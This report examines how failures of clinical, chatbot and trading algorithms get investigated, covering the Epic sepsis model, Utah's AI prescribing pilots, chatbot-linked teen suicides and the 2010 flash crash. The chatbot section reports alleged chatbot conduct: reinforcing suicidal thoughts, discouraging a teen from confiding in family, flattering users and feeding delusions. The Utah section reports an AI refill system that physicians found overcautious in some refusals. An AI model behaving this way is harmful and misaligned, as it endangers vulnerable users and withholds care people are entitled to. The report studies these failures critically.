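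*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that studies at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One likely reason for the poor results was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the warning may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the first version's statistical method with a large set of decision trees, and a hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis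 cases at each.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four, but the exclusions in the last column seriously qualify that result. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan, they made up almost a third of the cases. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong, Currey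 and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

Hospitals use different alert thresholds, so an investigator who explained a missed case at one could not assume that the same explanation held at another. A score of 20, for example, would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at MetroHealth. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. Whether a federal agency could make those organizations replace the first version depends largely on whether the model is legally a medical device.

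### When software is a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice, from the definition of a device. To qualify for this exclusion under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must meet all four conditions below, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also reviews.

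| Condition for the exemption | The Epic Sepsis Model |
|---|---|
| The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor | Probably meets it, because the model uses results already in the record, though repeated vital signs might count as a pattern |
| It displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Meets it |
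| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Open to argument, because the model produces a risk score and an alarm |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it | Doubtful, because a score does not explain itself and sepsis leaves little time to check |

In guidance issued in September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a narrow view of what counts as a recommendation. It treated risk scores for a specific disease, and alarms that call for an urgent decision, as more than recommendations. Its examples of software that still counted as a device included a program that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, so on that reading the Epic Sepsis Model is a device.

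But the guidance came four years after Epic released the model and more than a year after the Michigan study. It is also not binding on companies and only explains how the FDA interprets the law, so the agency would have to take separate action against a product already in use. The FDA can review this kind of software, as it did in April 2024 when it authorized a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

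On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 document with a revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The agency did not ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes that were more than minor. Even so, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

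The FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Previously, software generally had to offer the clinician several options to qualify for the exemption. The change probably makes little difference to a sepsis alarm, because a nurse who sees a high score still has to decide quickly whether to act and cannot easily check how the model calculated it. The second version's many decision trees are harder to check than the first version's single formula.

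### Who must report a failure

Software outside the definition of a device does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Those requirements include reporting failures. A company that considers its product exempt will therefore not send the reports that might show the FDA that the product is dangerous.

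For devices, part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out who must report. A manufacturer must report an event within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and it normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients may report but don't have to. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause, which is the only investigation these rules guarantee.

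The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which contains few about AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found 489 reports, all about 36 of the devices. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may also have caused harm. As with the crash reports that carmakers send to NHTSA, the count depends on who notices a failure and connects it to the product.

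In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues studied the reports on about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing the devices' safety. They argue that its categories are better suited to broken parts than to models that become less accurate because the patient population has changed.

A failure to warn is especially unlikely to appear in MAUDE. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but when a sepsis score stays low, no alert appears and the patient's decline looks like the disease itself. Someone would have to look up the old scores and suspect that a better model would have caught the case. Even then, the miss might not count as a malfunction, which the rules define as a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended. If a model usually misses two thirds of cases, one more miss is normal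 performance. The Michigan researchers found the problem by comparing thousands of stays, and no single stay would have revealed it.

### What accreditors, medical boards and courts can find out

The Joint Commission, a private organization that accredits most American hospitals, expects them to analyze the causes of "sentinel events" within 45 business days. These are events that result in death or serious harm and are not mainly due to the natural course of the patient's illness. A hospital could easily attribute a death from undetected sepsis to the illness and never start the analysis. If it does, its staff can examine the alert settings and the response on the ward, but they cannot require Epic to share its internal tests. Hospitals usually keep these analyses confidential and may choose not to send them to the Joint Commission. England, by contrast, has a national body that investigates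 safety problems across its hospitals.

State medical boards oversee people, and a software company has no medical license for them to revoke. In Utah, health professionals must give the state licensing division information about patient care when the division or a board requests it, and hospitals must report certain events involving clinicians within 60 days, according to Horty Springer's *Utah Reporting Statute*. A board can find out whether a doctor ignored an alert, but it has much less reason to ask why there was no alert.

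A malpractice suit can go further, because a court can order the hospital to hand over its logs and the software company its documents. But the family has to sue first, and relatives of someone who died of sepsis may never learn that a program was calculating a score. Such a case mainly concerns whether the clinicians gave reasonable care, not how the model performs in other hospitals.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

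In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. Doctronic's system may renew 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new prescription or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity, photograph the old label or bottle and answer health questions. The software also checks a national pharmacy database.

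The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces human review in stages. A physician must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterward. They then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage, with review of a 10 percent sample instead of every decision.

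The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of April 20, the board (2026) recommended suspending it immediately because each refill requires a clinical decision about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. Officials said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The AI office keeps the power to change or cancel the pilot. As of July, five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The office has since formed a joint working group with the board.

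Early results are mildly encouraging. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share of recommendations supported by at least one physician to 97 percent. When the AI did not approve a renewal, physicians considered it too cautious 31 percent of the time. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. A physician's agreement also shows only that the decision looked reasonable given the information the software had gathered. As a commentator told Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't.

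Utah went further in October and let AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne.

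A serious injury from one of Doctronic's renewals would be the harder test. Suppose the system renews apixaban, a blood thinner on its list, for a patient who has started taking ibuprofen every day and who then bleeds severely. An investigator would want to know whether the software asked about ibuprofen, what the patient answered, and whether the software recognized the danger of combining the two drugs. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision, which should help. The patient's doctor might hold other relevant records. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) in May, the AI office considered whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot.

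The AI office would be the first candidate to investigate. Doctronic must tell the office about any harmful outcome from a renewal that the company learns of, but the agreement sets no specific deadline. Patients can also complain to the office directly. The office can request further information and end the pilot, but it would be examining an arrangement it had approved itself. Congress avoided this conflict in aviation by separating the NTSB from the regulator.

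The licensing division, which would normally pursue unlicensed prescribing, has agreed not to do so for renewals that follow the agreement. It has also agreed not to act against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relies on the AI, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. These protections end if Doctronic breaks the terms and cannot fix the problem. The division can still discipline clinicians for other misconduct.

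The FDA might also have authority, but Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

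Injured patients keep the right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla protects that right more explicitly by barring the company from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for harm from the AI's output. A lawsuit may therefore be the best way to obtain the records of a wrong prescription. Doctronic must also describe any harm to users in a final report to the AI office, which reports its findings from the pilots to the legislature. The Doctronic agreement does not require anyone to publish the cause of an individual injury.

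## Chatbots linked to deaths and self-harm

When someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, no American agency is required to investigate whether or how the chatbot contributed. A medical examiner determines how the person died but does not test the language model. Most of what the public knows about such deaths comes from relatives who read the conversations afterward and sued.

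Two cases have drawn the most attention. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose users create and chat with invented personalities. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both families' accounts are allegations, and both companies contested them in court. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

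### What the families found

Setzer's family found many of his conversations on his phone, and his mother, Megan Garcia, quoted them in the suit she filed in October 2024. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

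Screenshots can mislead, though, because Character.AI let users edit a character's replies. The company told reporters in 2024 that Setzer had rewritten some replies to make them more explicit. Its server records could confirm or refute this, but the company was investigating itself. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's final words because Character.AI considered them confidential trade secrets.

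The last exchange in Garcia's complaint is role-play about the boy coming home to the character. He had mentioned suicide in earlier conversations, so a person who remembered them might have recognized the danger. It is unclear whether the model still had access to those messages when it replied, or whether a separate filter was checking the conversation. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder some months before. The published messages don't show whether the app caused his distress, deepened it, or failed to get help to a boy who was already in danger.

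Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. After his death, his father searched his phone and found thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations. The parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family, and that nobody had stepped in even though OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence.

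OpenAI denied causing the death. In its answer that November, it argued that Raine had shown signs of risk for years and had violated its terms of use by evading its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' numbers may be correct, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still carry on a conversation that a trained counselor would have handled very differently. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whose excerpts are more representative.

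The closest thing to a public technical explanation came from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a blog post on the day the Raines sued that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is plausible, and OpenAI's engineers are well placed to know, but the company was describing its models in general and did not apply the explanation to Raine's conversations.

Counting deaths among users would not show what caused them either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whether the chatbot harms them, helps them or makes no difference. A study of chatbots comparable to the Michigan test of sepsis alerts would need conversations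 from many users and a way to learn what happened to those users.

### Three federal agencies with a partial claim

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) would be the most natural investigator if a chatbot were a consumer product. The law covers an "article" or a component of one, and the commission has dealt with software inside physical goods. In 2014 it announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest smoke alarms, to be fixed by a software update, because a wave of the hand could accidentally delay an alarm. But a chatbot that people reach through a website has no physical product of its own, and although the phone they use to reach it is an article, the phone is not defective.

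In May 2025, in the best-known ruling on a related question, Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the Character.AI app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The ruling makes it easier to argue that software is a product. But Conway was applying state injury law at an early stage of one case, and her decision does not bind the CPSC.

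The kind of harm is less of an obstacle, because the CPSC's statute defines a risk of injury to include a risk of death. If chatbots counted as consumer products, their makers would have to promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard to the commission. This duty might matter more than the power to order a recall, since the commission would no longer have to learn of a death from a lawsuit.

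The FDA has jurisdiction over a chatbot only if the company intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. An app marketed for relaxation or better sleep can usually stay outside device regulation as a low-risk "general wellness" product, but an app promoted as a treatment for depression is probably a device. The exemption for decision support software doesn't apply to such an app, because it covers advice to health professionals, not patients.

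This test is hard to apply to companion chatbots because their users decide what to use them for. Character.AI's users could talk to "therapist" and "physician" characters, and some discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with them, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The company could reply that users create the characters and that it warned people the characters were not real. The FDA would have to decide whether the company intended a medical use, while the family of a harmed child would want to know what the character told the child.

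The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which the FDA had yet authorized. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that gave therapy to adults with major depression, and then variations such as selling it without a prescription. Members discussed the danger that a model would miss signs of suicidal thinking, how its behavior might change after release, and when a human clinician should take over. Their advice does not bind the FDA. It also mostly concerned products that companies would openly sell as therapy, so even strict rules for those might not have covered the apps that Setzer and Raine used.

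The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest in demanding information. On September 11, 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, approve characters, make money from users' attention, and enforce age limits.

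These are close to the questions a safety investigator would ask, though they concern general practices rather than any one death. The FTC had published no findings by the start of 2026, and the law does not require it to publish any. Its earlier study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a staff report in September 2024. If this study takes as long, an AI company might have replaced every model covered by the orders before it ends.

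### What the states have sued over

State attorneys general have acted more quickly, mainly under laws against deceiving consumers. In August 2025 Texas began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over possible privacy violations and misleading mental health services, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. Kentucky's attorney general has since sued Character.AI, alleging that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this.

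On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They coordinated the suits and share counsel, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouraging or failing to discourage suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. They also allege that OpenAI released models without enough safety testing, and that it used the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. A second group of claims concerns children's data. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported OpenAI's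 reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so.

A state could win on the main claim by showing that OpenAI misled parents, without explaining why a model gave a particular answer. The claim about testing is more likely to lead to an explanation, because it gives the states a reason to demand OpenAI's test records, though the public might not see them.

Attorneys general can also press a company informally. According to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" after talking with Altman about a suit over a teenager's suicide, and he thought OpenAI was working urgently on changes. Such meetings may well get results faster than a lawsuit, but they don't leave a public account of what went wrong.

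That December, dozens of attorneys general came closer to asking for safety investigations. In a letter to leading AI companies, they called for outside auditors who could test models for sycophantic and delusional output and publish the results without a company's approval. The letter itself had no legal force.

Congress could also narrow the states' role. In May 2026, a coalition of 44 attorneys general opposed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, a federal bill that would override many state laws on online safety and chatbots (California Attorney General's Office, *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe*, 2026).

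### What lawsuits reveal and settlements close off

It is reasonable to argue that courts and consumer law are enough. A plaintiff whose suit is not dismissed early can obtain internal emails and test results and question engineers under oath, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to act before a verdict. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025, while several families were suing it. It called the changes "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. A federal body that examined chatbots' answers would also face First Amendment objections, which companies have already raised in court.

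The lawsuits have so far produced more public information about these deaths than the federal agencies have. But a lawsuit starts only if a family gets into the account, understands what it finds and is willing to make it public. Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, is one of the parents suing OpenAI in San Francisco. He told reporters that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. He believes the conversations convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A parent with only the transcript can't rerun the conversation on the same model or find out whether OpenAI had seen the pattern in other users.

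In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed her case in October. A trial set for November would have tested the competing accounts of the edited messages and of the app's effect on her son. The settlement may have been the right choice for the family, but it means no court will decide what caused his death. Any internal documents her lawyers obtained in confidence will probably stay confidential.

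### Who keeps the records when the company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. These records are therefore most of the evidence of how its chatbots interacted with users, and the bankruptcy made them an asset for sale.

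In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page standard sale contract contained none of them. Under the contract, investigations by attorneys general also would not count as a material adverse effect on the deal. The company asked the court for a sale free of claims and other encumbrances "to the fullest extent authorized" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

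On November 14, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million plus some liabilities. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge would approve the bidder only if the company named the backer, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

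A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' private chats. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. The states argued that the deal would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. They also noted that the policy had told users the company did not sell their personal information for money. They asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, citing earlier cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy such models.

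Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company rejected descriptions of the deal as a sale of user data to a data buyer. The new owner will run the platform, and adults' chats will transfer so that adults can keep using their accounts. The accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

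Excluding children's data helps protect their privacy, but it also leaves the records most relevant to deaths like Setzer's with a bankrupt company that is selling its platform. The announcement doesn't specify whether the company will delete or preserve those records, or who would answer a subpoena for them in a few years. Jones notes that it is still unclear whether Setzer's own chats remain in the data. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

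Destroying a model that a company trained on children's conversations, as the states propose, would stop the company from profiting from those conversations, but would also make it impossible for investigators to test how the model responded to a child in distress. The court could require the company to lock away a copy first. An official appointed Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman on November 18, but nobody in the case is specifically responsible for identifying which records a later safety investigation might need.

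### Evidence and privacy

An investigator would need several kinds of records to explain a death like Setzer's or Raine's, and the company holds most of them.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete conversation log, with edits and deletions | Who wrote each message and what came before it | The company; part of it may be on the user's phone |
| Exact model version, hidden instructions and settings | Whether the same conversation leads to the same kind of reply again | The company |
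| Risk scores, flags and any human review | What the company had detected, and when | The company |
| Safety tests from before release | Whether the company knew of the weakness | The company and any outside testers |
| Medical and family history | What else was happening in the person's life | Doctors and relatives |

The model version matters because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. A single bad reply might be rare, or it might be what the model usually produces at that point in a conversation. To find out which, an investigator would have to run the conversation many times on the original model. Running it on a later model would then show whether the company had fixed the problem. Raine used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, though the company may have kept a copy.

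The risk scores could be just as revealing. Character.AI assigned them to users it had flagged, and the attorneys general listed them among the data for sale. Investigators would mainly need to find out why nobody acted if a user had a high score for weeks before a death, but they would need to examine the detection software if the score was low.

Users have good reasons not to want their conversations kept. People tell chatbots things they have told no one else, often about relatives and friends who never agreed to it. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI "therapist," it said that "anything you share here stays just between you and me." A real therapist's notes have legal protection that conversations with such a character mostly lack. Some of the people who most need help might stop writing to chatbots if they believed a government investigator might read their messages.

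A copyright dispute has already shown how hard it is to balance access to chatbot conversations against users' privacy. In May 2025, at the request of The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. The duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A safety investigator comparing how a model treats many distressed users would need a similar sample, and removing names does not always protect people's identities when they describe their lives in detail.

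Aviation law offers a useful precedent for handling the records of a single death. Pilots objected to cockpit voice recorders for some of the same reasons users would object to keeping chat logs. NTSB investigators may hear the whole recording, but Congress barred the Board from releasing the audio, and the Board publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.

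## Trading and lending algorithms

Banks, brokers and exchanges must keep detailed records, and government examiners inspect many of them routinely, so anyone investigating a financial algorithm starts with much better evidence than the relatives of a chatbot user do. But when American share prices collapsed for a few minutes on May 6, 2010, two federal agencies took almost five months to publish their full report, which did not mention a trader whom prosecutors later accused of contributing to the crash. In 2019 a New York regulator investigated complaints that Apple's credit card discriminated against women. It obtained data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no violation, but it never publicly explained why the software had offered one man 20 times his wife's credit limit.

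### The minutes of the flash crash

The 2010 crash began in futures, which the CFTC regulates, and spread to shares, which the SEC regulates. The futures contract was the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on a CME Group exchange.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that followed a fixed rule and was not AI in today's sense. Each minute, the program tried to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 9,000 in the next.

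High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began selling too, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

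By then the fall had reached the stock market, because traders who profit from small price differences between futures and shares had been buying the cheaper E-minis and selling shares. Many firms' automated systems stopped trading because the sudden price moves might have meant their data was wrong. With few real buyers left, some orders matched placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. The fall briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to NBC 5. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

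### The joint report and its critics

The CFTC and the SEC worked together to explain the crash of May 6, 2010, though no law required either agency to do so. They released preliminary findings on May 18 and final ones on September 30, and a joint advisory committee issued recommendations in February 2011 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The preliminary report was 151 pages long and offered six working hypotheses, which Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) called "not very illuminating."

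The September report put the large sale at the start of the chain of events. It noted that the same company had made a similar sale earlier that year over more than five hours, using several methods that accounted for price and time. The report did not name the seller, but in May Reuters had used an internal CME document to identify it as Waddell & Reed, a money manager in Kansas.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the findings did not convince everyone in the trading business. CME replied the next day that the sale made up less than 9 percent of E-mini volume while it was under way, and that the company sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Nanex, a market data firm, obtained records of the company's trades and argued that the company's program had mostly posted offers and waited for buyers, so it had not driven the price down by itself.

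CME's figures are compatible with the agencies' account. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the five-second halt, while high-frequency traders were never willing to hold more than a few thousand combined. A persistent seller can therefore matter more than its share of the volume suggests. But the same sale might have done little harm on a calmer day or if fewer buyers had withdrawn. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

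### The trader the report left out

In April 2015 the Justice Department and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Sarao's software placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so they almost never led to a trade. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling pressure.

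According to the CFTC, his orders at times made up more than a fifth of the visible sell orders in the E-mini market on May 6, and he changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. He turned the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC's head of enforcement described the resulting imbalance as one of the conditions that led to the crash.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016 and received a year of home detention in 2020. The plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not how much he had contributed to the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed.

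The CFTC missed Sarao even though it could get every E-mini order from CME in 2010. Its analysis grouped traders by their completed trades, but his scheme depended on orders he did not complete. An outside trader later noticed the pattern in the order data and took it to the CFTC. The CFTC and SEC never revised their joint report to include him. In aviation, by contrast, a party to an investigation can petition the NTSB to reconsider its findings if new evidence appears.

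### A record of every order

The SEC's data problem was worse. No single database followed an order from one exchange to another. To reconstruct the day, the SEC had to collect records of more than 19 billion shares traded and price quotes for over 7,800 securities at every exchange for each millisecond.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators' older sources of trading data included electronic blue sheets, a system they had used since the late 1980s to request records from brokers, and separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and some options exchanges. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error because they used different formats and sometimes had no common field for matching an order. The SEC (2016) still called the regulators' data systems "outdated and inadequate."

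Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a database that follows each order across all exchanges from placement to execution or cancellation. It adopted the rule in 2012 but left the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build the system together. They declared it complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

SEC staff used the trail to uncover an alleged $47 million scheme in which a trader repeatedly bought or sold just ahead of a large investor's orders, as Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the commission. But the trail covers only shares and listed options, as the brokers' trade association SIFMA (2026) notes, so it would not have shown Sarao's orders or the mutual fund company's sale, which were both in futures. If another crash began in the E-mini market, the SEC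 and CFTC would still have to combine their data.

The trail has also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year and process about 14.6 trillion records. The system handled 154 trillion market events in 2024, and the exchanges and FINRA first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the funding plan but put its decision on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Cost cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

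The American Securities Association, which represents smaller financial firms, also objected on privacy grounds, calling the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information." In several steps between 2020 and January 2026, the SEC let the exchanges drop customers' Social Security numbers, birth dates, names and addresses. This reduces the damage a hacker could do, but an investigator who finds a suspicious series of orders now has to use another source, such as the old blue sheets, to learn who placed them.

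On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that exchanges and brokers would send much the same data directly to the commission, and that Congress would fund the system through appropriations. The public can comment until January 25, 2027. In August, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had warned that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). A single owner would be easier to hold responsible for the data, but the trail would depend on Congress for funding each year.

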